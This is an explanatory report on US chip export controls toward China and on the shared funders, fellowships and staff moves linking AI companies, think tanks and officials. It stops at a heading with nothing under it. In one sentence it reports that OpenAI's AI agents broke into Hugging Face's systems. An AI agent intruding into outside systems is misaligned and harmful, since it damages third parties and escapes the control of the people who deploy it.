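# Shared funders, staff and advisers among AI companies, think tanks and officials in US policy on AI and China

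## What are US officials deciding about AI and China, and who advises them?

US policy on artificial intelligence and China is largely about which computer chips American companies may sell, to whom and on what terms. A few federal offices decide this. Think tanks and AI companies advise them, and people move among all three. Jason Matheny, for example, was founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, then led White House policy on technology and national security, and in July 2022 became president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises government, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) on Congress's website. While at RAND, he was one of the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models.

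Nothing in that record shows that one post influenced what Matheny did in another. It does raise the broader questions of how many such ties exist among the companies, think tanks and offices that write the rules, and whether they have narrowed the range of views that officials hear.

### How an export control works

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips and the tools that make them. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the buyer and the buyer's intended use. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, sellers have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters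 or ultimate parent in China, even if the office that receives them is in a third country.

Companies can export goods that require a licence if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves their applications. Approval depends heavily on the review policy, the standing instruction to the officials who read the applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they start from a refusal, and under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its merits. BIS can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026 it moved Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the strict conditions, under which the exporter had to, among other things, certify that US supply was sufficient, have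 a third party in the United States test the chips, and guard against unknown customers and remote users.

The Entity List names companies and other organisations instead of goods. The government may list one if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a risk of doing so. Under the Federal Register (2008) notice that set out this standard, the conduct need not involve controlled goods. Sellers need a licence to supply a listed organisation, and each entry has its own policy for reviewing licence applications.

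An interagency panel, the End-User Review Committee, decides which companies go on the Entity List. BIS's *End-User Review Committee (ERC)* lists Commerce (the chair), Defense, Energy and State as voting members and the Treasury as a non-voting adviser. BIS regulations require a majority vote to add a name and a unanimous vote to remove one. Any one of the four voting departments can therefore keep a company on the list, but Commerce cannot block an addition if the other three vote for it.

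Officials above BIS make the larger decisions. In a January 2024 report, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) welcomed the fact that the White House had begun to exert more control over BIS under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden. By November 2026, BIS (2026) was publicly describing a rule issued in its own name as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. The rule was one of the most important chip rules of the year, and the Treasury had helped to write it despite having no vote on the Entity List.

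According to *Scoop*, an Axios report (Caputo and Curi, 2026), five officials met in the White House Situation Room on November 5 to discuss Nvidia chips that companies were suspected of diverting to China: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, and Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser. The group then went to Trump, who called Elon Musk, the owner of an AI developer, before deciding. The account rests on unnamed sources, and the Commerce Department denies one part of it, a confrontation between Bessent and Lutnick. If the rest is right, someone who wants to change a chip rule need not persuade BIS, because persuading the Treasury, the National Security Council or the president may be enough.

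### The main rules since 2022

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates the US effort to restrict China's access to advanced semiconductors from 2018. The rules that most directly affect AI came later.

- October 2022: BIS began to require licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. It also restricted the help that Americans could give to advanced chipmaking there.
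- October 2023: BIS tightened those rules and covered more types of chipmaking equipment. It also extended the equipment licences beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes a further novelty, a control on the weights of closed AI models, meaning the learned numbers that make up a model whose developer keeps them private. Most companies had until May 15 to comply. That month BIS, now under Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it formally rescinded most of it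 only in November 2026.
- April 2025: The Trump administration halted exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit within the existing limits. Three months later, Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, reported, it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume.
- December 2025: Trump announced on December 8 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and its competitor AMD the MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the government. BIS put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026, as a legal summary on JD Supra sets out.
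- November 2026: BIS issued a rule on remote access, in force from November 19. It requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing capacity to Chinese companies.

The H200 fee is legally a tariff. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, and a licence condition requires them to pass through the United States on their way to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, US customs collects 25% of the chips' value as an import tariff, and the chips undergo a security review before they go to China.

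The remote-access rule closes a gap in the earlier controls, which applied only to exports of physical chips. A Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, without importing anything. The new threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, and it applies to one data centre or to several that are linked and operate as one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres already serving Chinese customers on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

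Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter control that has moved "in fits and starts". That description fits 2025 and 2026 only loosely. The same administration blocked one chip and then allowed it, approved a much stronger one, and then restricted the renting of chips abroad. Which chips reach China also depends on Nvidia and Beijing. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation. The company gave no reason, but Beijing had restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

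### Racing, and who gains

Much of the argument over these rules is based on the idea that AI development is a race in which the United States must stay ahead of China, and that policy should serve that goal. Craig Singleton explained the importance of export controls in these terms at a briefing held by an advocacy group and summarised in FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026). "In the AI race, compute is power," he said, referring to the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. People who want to sell chips to China also want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about whether sales help or hurt its chances. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that selling China less powerful chips discourages it from developing its own and keeps it dependent on American technology.

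A person's position on racing is also poor evidence of their position on export controls, and vice versa. Someone might support the controls only to keep chips from the Chinese military, or in the hope that a slower China would let everyone slow down. Someone else might want an American lead but think that faster construction at home will secure it better than export controls.

AI companies have differing financial interests in these decisions. The controls reduce chip sellers' sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to AsiaOne, and included no such sales in its forecast for the following quarter. Companies that rent out computing capacity abroad stand to lose Chinese customers under the November 2026 rule.

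For the companies that train AI models, the controls work more like protection. Morrison Foerster describes their purpose as limiting Chinese companies' ability to obtain the compute they need to develop and deploy frontier AI. Those companies compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so controls that work as officials intend also hold back commercial rivals, whether or not anyone in government had that in mind. When advanced chips are scarce, each one sold to China also leaves one fewer for American buyers, which helps to explain why the January 2026 rule has exporters certify that American supply is sufficient.

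Still, model developers do not gain from every control. The diffusion rule would have required export licences for their own closed model weights. Some companies, including Microsoft and Google, both train models and rent out computing capacity, so the same rule can lose them customers while hampering their competitors. A company's financial interest in an outcome is not evidence that its arguments are insincere, let alone wrong.

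### The outside advisers

FDD Action argues that BIS lacks the technical capacity to enforce its existing controls. If so, it has reason to seek outside help from people who understand chips, data centres and Chinese companies. Companies and think tanks can also submit formal comments on the November 2026 rule, which BIS has opened to public comment for 60 days. Seven research organisations appear repeatedly in the debate.

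- CSET, the Georgetown centre that Matheny founded, studies the security effects of new technologies.
- RAND is a large nonprofit research organisation that has long worked for the US military and other parts of government.
- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank for defence and foreign policy.
- The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) covers similar ground on a larger scale and has its own AI centre. It published a discussion of the remote-access rule, Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, the day before the rule took effect.
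- The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a foreign policy institute whose researchers include specialists in Chinese AI policy.
- The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) works on technology policy and American competitiveness.
- The Institute for Progress, the youngest of the seven, promotes policies to speed up science, technology and innovation.

### Ties, influence and conflicts of interest

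Four kinds of tie connect these organisations with companies, foundations and government: money, fellowships, seats and job moves. Money means a grant, donation or contract from a company or foundation. In a fellowship, an outside body selects a person, and often pays them, to work in a government office for a limited time. A seat is a place on a governing board, trust or advisory committee. In a job move, someone leaves one of these sectors to work in another. Matheny has made several job moves and held at least two seats, as an Anthropic trustee and, according to CSET, as a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended policy changes to the government.

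Researchers can often count shared funders, staff and advisers using public sources such as grant records, staff pages and lists of trustees. These counts will miss friendships, private meetings and phone calls, which may matter more.

A tie is also different from influence. A think tank influenced a rule only if officials would have decided otherwise without it, and a grant record can't establish that, because the funder may have picked a think tank that already agreed with it. People can also influence officials without any of the four ties. Huang, for example, lobbied as the head of a company. Caputo and Curi report that he largely succeeded in convincing Trump and Lutnick that selling less powerful chips to China was good for national security.

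A conflict of interest arises when a person who owes a duty to one body has an interest or loyalty elsewhere that could interfere with that duty. It exists even if it never affects the person's judgement, so careful people deal with it in advance. Matheny left Anthropic's trust in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to a company notice quoted in an online discussion, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The notice does not suggest that the trusteeship had affected anything RAND published.

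The same distinction applies to those who favour chip sales. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported that critics have asked whether Lutnick's ties to Chinese companies and his friendship with Huang contributed to lax oversight of Nvidia's sales. If the critics describe those ties correctly, they are grounds for asking about a conflict of interest, but showing influence would require evidence that a commerce secretary without such ties would have acted sooner.

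## Who funds the think tanks that study AI and China?

RAND gets most of its money from federal contracts, most of ITIF's published supporters are companies, and one foundation, Coefficient Giving, paid to create CSET. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and many of its grant pages still use the old name. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. No other private donor in CSET's or RAND's records has given nearly as much.

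### Coefficient Giving's grants

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to launch CSET. The foundation explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that governments would face growing pressure to act on AI and would need good technical advice before they did. It also thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and wrote that the "single-minded pursuit" of it could make accidents and arms races more dangerous.

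The foundation also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and provoke harmful regulation, and it said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House, but the funding continued. The foundation added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million over three years that August. CSET, by then under a new director, Dewey Murdick, announced an increase of $42 million and a total above $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The foundation's three grants add up to $101.9 million, which is consistent with CSET's total, though CSET's $42 million figure is about $3 million higher than the foundation's $38.9 million.

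CSET's annual report gives no budget, but its donor list allows a rough estimate of Open Philanthropy's share of the funding. CSET's *Funding Policy* sorts donors into bands by how much they gave, and only Open Philanthropy is in the top band, for $10 million or more. Assuming the bands count all donations since 2019, Open Philanthropy supplied about 61% of the listed money if every other donor gave the most its band allows, and about 93% if they all gave the least.

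The foundation's AI gifts to RAND began nine months after Matheny became RAND's president. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant for the foundation, recommended both 2023 gifts. Matheny put part of the larger one, described in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, towards a new research centre on China. The table shows six gifts. The entry for the last is taken from Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), which copies the foundation's grant records.

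| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training programme; research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | China research centre; training programme; RAND's graduate school; research fund |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
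| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend the first five gifts. It explained the $2.5 million gift by saying it had "been impressed with Matheny's past work" in intelligence research, at CSET and in the White House. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records $6 million that Matheny was free to allocate and gave to that centre. Open Philanthropy seems to have been backing Matheny's judgment more than commissioning particular studies.

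The six gifts total $39.5 million. *The Rand Corporation*, Grantable's compilation of tax filings, shows almost the same amount, $39.3 million, from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna make most of their grants, but the match is a coincidence. The filings cover payments for every purpose in 2023 and 2024, while the six gifts concern only AI and run to September 2025. At most $29.5 million of the AI gifts fall in those two years, so at least $9.8 million of the Good Ventures money probably went to RAND's work on other subjects. Adding the two totals would count many of the same dollars twice.

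These sums are large but make up little of RAND's income. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* report revenue of $510.7 million in the year to September 2024 and $555.7 million in the following year. The October 2023 gift equals about 2% of the earlier year's revenue. The five gifts after the initial one total $34 million, or about 3% of revenue over the two years if RAND booked them all in that period. Federal agencies supplied 92% of RAND's US contract and grant revenue in the later year.

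However, RAND says it relies on donations to study questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. It received $32.7 million in donations in the first of those years, and the October 2023 gift equals nearly a third of that. The foundation may therefore matter far more to research on a new subject such as advanced AI than its share of RAND's total revenue suggests.

CNAS received less. Open Philanthropy records a three-year grant of $4.8 million, starting in 2022, for work on AI policy and governance. The foundation reportedly gave another $8.3 million in June 2025. It had also paid to publicise *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. The foundation took from that report the argument about superiority that it used to justify creating CSET. Danzig is also a small donor to CSET.

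### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, taking part in the $124 million round that the company announced in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and the other investors included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

In 2025 Moskovitz reportedly moved his Anthropic stake to charity. The blogger Kevin Bass, in a post on X calling for a congressional investigation of Anthropic, wrote that Good Ventures holds the shares (Bass 2026). He valued them at $500 million in early 2025 and at more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, which he said made them most of the foundation's portfolio. These figures are Bass's own, and he is accusing the company, so they are weak evidence for the exact amounts. A steep rise is plausible because Anthropic's valuation also rose steeply over that period.

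Giving the shares away changed the conflict of interest but did not remove it. Moskovitz no longer profits personally if the shares rise in value, but Good Ventures then has more to give. An export control that raised Anthropic's value by hampering its Chinese rivals could therefore slightly increase the money available for grants to think tanks that study such controls, even if nobody intended it.

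The foundation paid to launch CSET two years before Anthropic existed, so the shares cannot explain why it first took an interest in AI and national security. The RAND and CNAS grants came after the investment, so their timing does not show whether the shares influenced them.

Tallinn's giving follows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* records him giving that RAND centre about $1 million in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Two investors in Anthropic's 2021 round have therefore funded the centre.

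### Schmidt, the companies and other foundations

Schmidt has invested in AI and helped shape policy on it. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which Matheny also sat. When the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded and funded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which continues the commission's work and focuses mainly on competition with China. He also gave CSET between $100,000 and $999,999 in 2025, according to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

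Companies give to think tanks on several sides of the export control debate. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past financial year, but not how much each gave. The table compares this list with the bands in CSET's funding policy.

| Donor | CSET | ITIF |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $1 million to $9,999,999 (Google.org) | Listed (Alphabet) |
| Elon Musk's organisations | $1 million to $9,999,999 (Musk Foundation) | Listed (SpaceX) |
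| Microsoft | $15,000 to $199,999 | Listed |
| Apple | $15,000 to $199,999 | Listed |
| Scale AI | $15,000 to $199,999 | Not listed |
| Nvidia | $2,500 to $14,999 | Listed |
| Amazon | Not listed | Listed |
| Meta | Not listed | Listed |
| Anthropic | Not listed | Listed |
| OpenAI | Not listed | Not listed |
| Palantir | Not listed | Not listed |

CSET received between $200,000 and $499,999 from the safety fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The Reagan Foundation, whose Washington institute works on defence policy, lists OpenAI, Scale AI, Oracle and the defence contractors General Dynamics and Leidos as members. Google Cloud and Meta are bronze members of its Center for Peace Through Strength.

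ITIF has the broadest mix of chip-industry supporters, including Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, Samsung, Texas Instruments, TSMC and the Semiconductor Industry Association. Its president argued in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) that export controls have cost American companies revenue and pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei. Nvidia makes much the same case. But Anthropic, which has campaigned for tight controls, also supports ITIF. ITIF's list of supporters doesn't give amounts, so it is unclear from the list which company's money matters more.

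CNAS and CSIS also take corporate money. CNAS offers corporate partners access to its experts and a role in shaping its discussions of strategy and policy. Unlike a company that gives a research grant, a corporate partner is paying partly for contact. CSIS's *Our Donors* covers gifts of $5,000 or more in the year to September 2025 and separates companies and trade associations from foundations, governments and individuals.

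Older foundations also fund some of this work, and not always to help the US race China. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security* lists several grants to CNAS on AI and US-China relations. (The corporation is a foundation, separate from the Carnegie Endowment, which is a think tank.) In 2021 and 2023 it paid for unofficial talks on military AI among experts from nuclear-armed states, including China and Russia. A 2022 grant funded work on ways to bring Washington and Beijing back to economic negotiations, and a June 2024 grant supported research on competition in emerging technologies and more of the unofficial talks. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation has given CSET at least $1 million.

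Coefficient Giving looks more prominent than companies in these records partly because it discloses more. It publishes the amount and purpose of a grant, and in CSET's case it also published its doubts. Readers of ITIF's list can't tell whether a company gave $11,000 or $1 million, or whether the money was for a particular project.

### How money could change what think tanks publish

A funder can affect research without asking for a particular conclusion, most plainly by paying for work on some subjects and not others. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its topics. A new China centre will produce more work on China, whatever its researchers conclude, and officials will have more to read on that subject than on one without a funder.

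CSET's arrangement gives its staff more freedom. When Murdick announced the 2021 funding, he said it let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term projects. The centre says it sets its agenda based on policymakers' questions and its own staff's interests. Long grants like this reduce a funder's control over each study, but they make a centre more dependent on that funder when the grant is up for renewal.

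Hiring can matter as much as topics. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined CSET's founding team, and in September 2025 she became its interim executive director. The 2019 grant also counted training people for policy jobs among CSET's goals, and by 2021 former staff were working at the National Security Council and the White House science office. A foundation that pays for training therefore helps to decide who will be qualified for such jobs later, even if it never proposes a candidate. (Its support for fellowships, which place people in government directly, raises the same issue.)

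Self-censorship is harder to observe. A researcher who expects to seek renewal of a grant may drop a criticism without being told to, and this would not appear in any donor list. The risk should be greatest where one funder dominates, as at CSET, and smaller at ITIF, which has dozens of corporate donors, some of which disagree with each other. Government funding also creates this risk, since RAND has reason not to annoy the agencies that supply most of its revenue.

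Funding also determines which organisations survive. CSET depends on funders outside Georgetown, and the 2021 grant was meant to sustain it through 2025. Its list of gifts received in 2025 does not include Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, and the only donors of $1 million or more were Google.org and an individual, Craig Falls. This suggests that CSET may come to rely more on other donors, including Google. The foundation has not necessarily withdrawn, however, since CSET may still have been spending earlier grants.

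None of this shows that funders got the conclusions they wanted. CSET's main funder distrusted the pursuit of technological superiority, yet in 2025 the centre called its spring symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". Nvidia gave CSET a small sum that year, and one of the centre's analysts told CNBC that export controls had left China's chipmaking significantly behind. A symposium title and a remark to a reporter are weak evidence about a whole research programme, but they do count against the idea that a think tank simply repeats its donors' views.

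### How think tanks protect their independence

CSET requires employees to tell their managers about outside interests that might overlap with their work. The centre records these interests in an internal register, reviews them twice a year and whenever a project starts, and may take someone off a project or add a disclosure to a report. Georgetown's rules on financial conflicts also apply. Outsiders cannot see the register, so they must trust the centre to act on it. Rules about employees' interests also do little to address the whole centre's dependence on a donor.

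Many think tanks take no institutional positions. CSET says it does not lobby or advocate policies, although its publications may assess which actions would improve security. RAND says it does not advocate specific policies, and CNAS and CSIS leave positions to their individual scholars. This practice makes it harder for a donor to buy an institutional endorsement and lets colleagues disagree in public. It offers less protection against a donor's influence on topics and hiring, because a think tank with no official view can still employ mostly people who agree with each other.

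Disclosure helps readers judge for themselves only if it is specific and appears where they will see it. In the article on chip controls, Castro discloses that ITIF's supporters include corporations but does not name Nvidia, whose sales the article's argument would help. Readers would have to find ITIF's website to learn of the connection. An author needs only one sentence to name donors with a direct interest in the subject.

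### The accusation of September 2026

Bass's post made these funding ties a political controversy. It focused first on METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed as an outside evaluator. Bass argued that METR depends on funders whose money comes largely from Good Ventures, and therefore from shares in Anthropic, and concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". The same funders support the Tarbell Center, which helps to pay for journalism about AI. Bass reasoned that as Anthropic grows, there is more money both to spread alarm and to pay those who propose to deal with it.

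Crozier (2026) took up the charge in the Washington Examiner three days later, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 then reported in *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026) that nearly six million people on X were following the story and that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who rejects predictions of doom, had shared it.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) portrayed the evaluators as too close to the state, rather than to a company as Bass had. It objected that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government, and likened AI safety experts to the people who had policed speech on social media.

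By the time of the dispute, allies of President Trump were working to cast Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported on September 24 in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. Some of those who repeated the accusation therefore had a partisan motive, but the accusation could still be true.

Both organisations that Bass named have long-standing policies that address part of the claim. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Tarbell says its funders have no say over what the journalists it supports write. If METR's statement is true, the claim about a payroll is wrong in the ordinary sense of the word. Anthropic does not decide which grants Good Ventures makes, and sharing a donor is not the same as employment.

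Bass's facts, if correct, also fit a more innocent explanation. People who feared advanced AI early on might well have invested in a company that promised to be careful and also funded groups to watch the industry. The organisations would then have a donor in common because of a shared worry that came before the shares were worth much. Even without a plan, they would not be fully independent of one another.

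A narrower concern remains, which Stan (2026) raised in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* ten days before Bass. She argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Her main example was Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI had brought in Redwood to investigate after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If Bass is right about the shares, a foundation with a large stake in Anthropic was supporting the investigators of Anthropic's closest competitor. Nothing suggests that this affected Redwood's findings, but a full disclosure would mention the potential conflict.

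Funding that traces back to Anthropic's shares is a reason to check RAND's arguments on China more carefully. Direct gifts from Nvidia are at least as good a reason to check those of ITIF, which is on the other side of the export control debate.

The sums may soon be much larger. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public.

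## How do fellowships place outside experts in government?

Foundations also pay for fellowships that give a congressional office or an agency an extra expert for a year or two, usually at no cost to the host. Offices accept because they have few experts of their own. House committee staff fell from 2,233 people in 1992 to 1,170 in 2023, according to *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026). Most of the fall came in one year, after Newt Gingrich's Republicans won the House in 1994 having promised to cut committee staff by a third. The total dropped from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995. Lenhart, a former congressional aide, argues that lobbyists now heavily influence many bills and write some of them.

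Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is ...*, reported in October that no member of the House appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who has co-sponsored three export control bills, was about to hire the first such aide. In other offices, one aide handles AI along with several other subjects and relies on committee staff for technical knowledge. These offices have good reason to accept a trained specialist whose salary someone else pays.

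### How the Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, places experts on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in government offices and think tanks. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had the idea while recruiting for CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that many people who knew the technology had no policy experience, which made hiring them risky, and that he knew of few programmes that could train them.

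Applicants to Horizon's fellowship send a CV and short answers about their motives and experience, according to Opportunity Desk (2025), a listings site. Those who pass this stage do a paid work test and then a series of interviews. To limit bias, graders read application materials without knowing who wrote them.

Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, mostly online, learning who matters in Washington and how to write for policymakers. They then talk with possible hosts, and both sides must agree to a match. According to the timetable Opportunity Desk published, the 2026 class trained from January to March and looked for hosts in April and May, with full-time work starting in the summer. Placements last one or two years. Some fellows spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or an agency.

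Horizon pays the salary, and the fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, while recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. For the 2027 class, a notice at Rutgers University lists a range of $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience.

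Horizon also helps fellows find permanent jobs, which may be the most valuable part of the programme for its funders. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reported that every fellow who had finished the programme was still working in policy or public service. Founders Pledge advises donors and was recommending Horizon to them, and at the time Horizon had placed only about 50 people, some of whom had not yet finished. Still, if most fellows stay on, two years of privately funded salary can lead to a much longer career in policy or public service.

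### Who pays for Horizon

Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the first class of fellows, in 2022. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity to receive the money, so the foundation hosted the programme for its first year. He says he ran it independently, but the foundation called it "our Technology Policy Fellowship" and the participants "our fellows" in its announcement.

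Horizon then became a separate organisation and looked for other donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* finds $30.1 million in grants to Horizon in tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, gave $11.8 million of that in 2023, or about 39%. Another 58% came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which manage accounts for donors and pass on their gifts. The filings do not name those donors, so Moskovitz and Tuna's share is at least 39% and could be much higher.

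Horizon says it takes no money from governments or companies, according to fundsforNGOs, a site for charities. Its written policy is to refuse donors who want to use the fellowship to bring about particular policies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation among its early supporters.

Horizon has had ties to senior technology officials under both Biden and Trump. Matheny, who served under Biden, once sat on its advisory board. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on filings and personnel data from 2024, lists Michael Kratsios as a board member. Trump later made Kratsios head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

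### Where Horizon's fellows go

The first class had 15 fellows, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy listed them with their hosts, and two-thirds went to think tanks:

- Ten joined think tanks, including two at the Carnegie Endowment and one each at CSIS and CSET.
- Three joined executive agencies: the Defense Department, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the government's cybersecurity agency.
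- Two went to Congress, one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office and the other to a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

Heinrich's fellow, Max Katz, came from Nvidia, where he helped the Energy Department use its supercomputers. None of the 15 biographies mentions China or export controls.

The programme has more than doubled in size since then. The 2025 class had 27 fellows, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. In an early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported placing more than 80 fellows since 2022 and announced another 35 for that year, its largest class.

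Those totals do not separate Congress, agencies and think tanks. The best partial count is in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which in late 2025 found fellows in both parties' congressional offices, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, which may explain some of the difference. The article also found placements at the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, and think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation, but gave no numbers for them.

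### Ben Buchanan and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Agencies can also borrow an expert who stays on the payroll of a university or nonprofit, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. Matheny, who was at the White House between March 2021 and June 2022, used the Act there to bring in Ben Buchanan to help write the administration's AI policy. Buchanan was a Georgetown professor who was then running CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity.

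Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes records of this arrangement released under the Freedom of Information Act. Under this arrangement, taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, paid for Buchanan's work.

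In a Horizon placement, by contrast, donors pay the whole salary and the host pays nothing. Any concern about private money paying for public work therefore applies more directly to Horizon's model than to Buchanan's appointment. His case does show a personal tie, since Matheny hired a colleague from the centre he had founded. Buchanan also kept a post at Georgetown to go back to.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected to such appointments in letters to agencies in 2024. He wrote that there were "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were shaping policy for their organisations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. He also claimed that large AI companies were influencing the Biden administration "from the inside".

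The Examiner supports a version of this charge by pointing out that Buchanan helped to restrict chip exports to China and that Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, urged Trump in a 2025 letter to keep the controls. But Anthropic sent the letter after Buchanan had done that work, and it may simply have backed a rule that suited it. The Examiner itself adds that ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated anyone's views.

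Buchanan told the paper that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden" and his senior aides. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts.

### Politico's investigation of October 2023

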